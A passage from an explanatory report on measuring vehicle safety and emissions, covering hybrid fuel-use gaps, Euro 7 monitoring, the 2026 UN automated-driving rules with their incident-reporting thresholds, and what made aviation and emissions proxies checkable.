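Most of the hybrid gap comes from overestimating how much people drive on electricity. The official figure is a weighted average of emissions in electric and engine mode. According to the same analysis, the weights were based on 84 percent of the distance being driven on electricity, but the real share was about 27 percent. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre in engine mode and nothing in electric mode, its official figure is 0.16 × 150 = 24 grams and its real one is 0.73 × 150 = 110 grams, or 4.6 times as much. The gap is wider still because the engines start in electric mode more often than the official test indicates. The EU has used field data to correct the proxy, lowering the assumed electric share for new models since 2025. However, manufacturers' carbon dioxide targets still depend on the official figures, and no car fails a requirement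 for burning more fuel than its test result.

The Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, extends continuous measurement to pollutants. Its on-board monitoring rules require cars to estimate their exhaust emissions, detect when emissions are too high and make the results available to authorities. The regulation set 29 November 2026 as its start date for new types of cars and vans. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the EU to vote for a UN regulation on the same subject, which would add an environmental passport for each vehicle and a display of environmental data for the driver. On-board monitoring can find a faulty car that no inspector would have picked for a test. But the manufacturer designs the sensors and the software that reads them, so regulators still need portable analysers to check whether the car's emissions estimates are correct.

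### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a separate agreement, including the US, China and Canada. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that both cover every system that performs the whole driving task, including systems that may ask a person to take over.

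The UN rules for automated driving systems require that a system be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They don't define either requirement by a rate of harm or a test score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single, bright-line performance metric. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria.

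Before approval, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities for controlling risk from development to the end of the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and show that each of these test environments is credible. The rules assume that the software does not learn while the car is in use, so the car on the road should behave like the one in the safety case until its software is updated. The driving system must also allow remote shutdown.

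The human benchmark is the closest thing in the rules to a pass mark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, complained that the draft neither defined the baseline nor specified how to demonstrate equivalence. A later proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), describes the driver as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. One company could use a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo does, and another could use crash statistics adjusted to exclude drunk drivers. Both companies' cars might satisfy an authority without anyone being able to compare them.

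The draft also contained absolute requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules. The Alliance objected that no system can avoid every collision and that traffic law often requires judgement. Both points are fair, but these requirements are among the few that an outsider could apply using a video of an incident. If regulators adopted the Alliance's alternative, a general test of unreasonable risk, an outsider would need the safety case to judge the same incident.

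### What manufacturers have to report

The vehicle must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events. The manufacturer monitors its vehicles, reports critical events promptly, sends a follow-up report within 30 days where the rules require one, and submits safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications as reportable. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two classes of event, critical and significant occurrences, meant to give regulators feedback on the rules.

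The draft counted an event as critical if an injury needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed away. The Alliance objected that someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a gentle bump can immobilise an automated car by slightly damaging a sensor. It preferred the thresholds in the US reporting order, which its members already use. The tow-away objection is good, because a company that fitted sturdier sensors would report fewer critical events without having safer cars. The objection to minor injuries is weaker, because an authority can detect a change in risk sooner from minor injuries than from serious ones, and can sort them by severity afterwards.

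Another threshold uses the crash recorder, which for passenger cars must save data under UN rules when speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. This works for collisions between cars but can miss collisions with pedestrians. A 1,900-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 40 km/h slows by only about 1.5 km/h from the impact, and hard braking adds about 4 km/h over the same interval. Unless the car has a pedestrian airbag or similar device that triggers the recorder separately, the event would have to qualify through the injury threshold, which requires the manufacturer to learn that somebody was hurt. One way to do this is to detect ambulances automatically, but the Alliance considers that unreliable.

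Proxies are harder still to check for heavy vehicles, because the crash-recorder rules for lorries and buses have no representative speed-change threshold. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would let manufacturers choose their own but not require them to. If two lorry makers pick different thresholds, the one with the more sensitive trigger will appear to have more critical events. Industry groups also warn in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that several existing triggers, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash.

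Other proposals concern what a report implies. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or someone else's fault. That is reasonable as long as manufacturers still report the collision. Another, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns performance problems that amount to an unreasonable risk, and would delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for exposure to hazards. That would push reporting towards lagging measures.

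None of this guidance is final. The drafting body asked for it to go to the UN forum in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

In the braking car example, a fleet exactly at its limits has 10,000 pedestrian conflicts, ten late responses and one serious injury over 100 million miles. The authority would receive a report of the injury, and might receive reports of some late responses if the manufacturer classed them as emergency manoeuvres. To check the pass mark, it would also need the number of conflicts, which is a count of exposure and not an occurrence. A safety performance indicator would supply the numbers of late responses and conflicts, provided the manufacturer included it in its periodic data.

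Regulators are still working out which indicators to use. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested candidates on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2, the US study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time-to-collision did so with 0.832, where guessing would score 0.5. But the data come from human drivers, and these scores do not measure how many near-misses lead to a crash, which regulators would need to know to set a pass mark.

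### Europe, China and the United States

The June vote did not bring the rules into force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, that was expected to take about a month. However, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect after that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

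It will then bind the countries that belong to the approval agreement and have not opted out, and they will recognise each other's approvals. The EU is expected to add it to its own system. EU law already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria. In those rules, the European Commission distinguishes in-service monitoring, which can use data from the manufacturer and other sources, from in-service reporting, which consists of data the manufacturer reports. An authority that wants to find events missing from the reports therefore has to obtain police, hospital or insurance data itself.

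China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, GlobalAutoRegs reports. China's representative had told the UN drafting body that the national rules built on the global draft but were more detailed. For example, the standard specifies how a car must stop itself when a person fails to take over. The car should aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic, stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, and turn on its hazard lights. An inspector can stage that situation and check the car's response, which is much harder to do with a requirement that the car be free from unreasonable risk.

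The global regulation has no legal force of its own in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and to give written reasons if it decides it cannot. US safety standards must be objective and measurable, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance supported the global regulation but argued that many of its process requirements do not fit that system. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and data reporting, and is taking comments until July 2027.

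The US requires companies to report crashes, and these reports provide most of the evidence on Waymo. NHTSA has asked to renew the requirement for three years in a streamlined form that focuses on safety-critical information. This would reduce the burden on companies, but leaving out any minor events would make the new data harder to compare with the old.

### The case for flexible rules

The main argument for this design is that no single test is sufficient. A lorry on a motorway, a robotaxi and a shuttle face different hazards, and no behavioural proxy is reliably linked to serious harm for all of them. A fixed set of scenarios would also encourage manufacturers to tune vehicles to the test, which is what made laboratory emissions tests unreliable. A safety case has to cover the hazards of the particular vehicle, and an authority can question any step in it.

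Flexible rules can also change as evidence arrives. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test will come from operational experience, so regulators should monitor outcomes closely and revise the rules. A detailed numerical standard written in 2026 might have set thresholds before anyone knew which ones mattered.

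The main objection to the safety-case approach is that outsiders can check less. Anyone with a portable analyser can measure a car's exhaust and compare it with the legal limit, but a researcher who doubts an automated car's safety case needs the argument, the test results and the fleet data, most of which the manufacturer holds. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supported the approach but also wanted independent review of safety cases, public summaries, and an international database of incidents. It also asked that manufacturers publish safety figures, near-misses and traffic violations for each system.

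The Alliance, which represents the car industry, makes a related complaint. It argues that regulating a company's processes does not establish a minimum level of safety, and that the result depends on the judgement of the people involved, even with third-party review. It reaches the opposite conclusion from AAMVA about how much oversight to add, but its criticism is sound. BP had safety processes at Texas City, and they did not prevent the 2005 explosion there.

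Authorities may also find the rules difficult to apply. The UK has listed places in Regulation No. 185 where a requirement has no matching assessment provision, or the reverse. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause, so a crash report might not show which claim in the safety case was wrong. As of April 2026, in-use safety assessment "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes an EU-funded project to develop it.

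These objections are a better argument for publishing more evidence than for returning to a fixed test. A company could keep its source code and detailed scenarios confidential and still publish its benchmark, its indicators and their thresholds, and the exposure for each count. Outsiders could then at least see whether the company met its own criteria and whether they had changed.

### What made height and emissions checkable

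| | Aircraft height-keeping | Vehicle emissions | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Fatal collisions per flight hour | Pollution in everyday use | Absence of unreasonable risk |
| Proxy and pass mark | Height errors, with permitted proportions | Grams per kilometre, with a legal limit | Evidence in a safety case, with criteria that the manufacturer justifies |
| Who measures in service | Regional monitoring agencies | Manufacturers, authorities and independent laboratories | Mainly the manufacturer |
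| What follows a failure | Repair or loss of permission to use the airspace | Recall, fines or loss of approval | Reports and investigation, with changes to the system where needed |

Feet and grams measure physical quantities with settled definitions, so two teams measuring the same vehicle should get the same answer within a known error. Whether a response is late depends on when a pedestrian became visible and which movements count as a conflict, and each company can define these differently.

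Both regimes also let someone other than the manufacturer take the measurement, which mattered more than the precision of the instruments. A precise altimeter cannot detect its own error, and laboratory readings of Volkswagen's emissions were accurate, but the cars emitted unusually little in the laboratory. In each case, someone found the discrepancy by measuring the same quantity in a way that the system under test did not control.

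Aviation has the strongest link between its proxy and harm, because the collision-risk model converts height errors into accidents per flight hour. If traffic becomes denser or navigation more accurate, analysts can rerun the model to check whether the old limits are still strict enough. For emissions, scientists can estimate how nitrogen oxides affect air quality and health, but the legal limit balances those effects against cost and available technology and was not derived from a tolerable number of deaths. The emissions regime can work without a closer link because road tests directly measure the pollution it is meant to limit.

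Automated driving could borrow aviation's independent measurement. A city could use roadside cameras to record how much time automated cars leave between themselves and crossing pedestrians, or how often they fail to stop for school buses, without asking the manufacturer for data. Fixed cameras would record only a small part of each journey, much as the first height-monitoring stations measured only the aircraft that flew over them. The collision-risk model would be harder to borrow. Two aircraft on neighbouring levels can collide in few ways, and the chance of each depends mainly on geometry, while a pedestrian's risk also depends on what the car detects and what both of them do next. The UN group responsible for the next phase of the rules has leading metrics on its work list and must deliver its proposals by January 2029.
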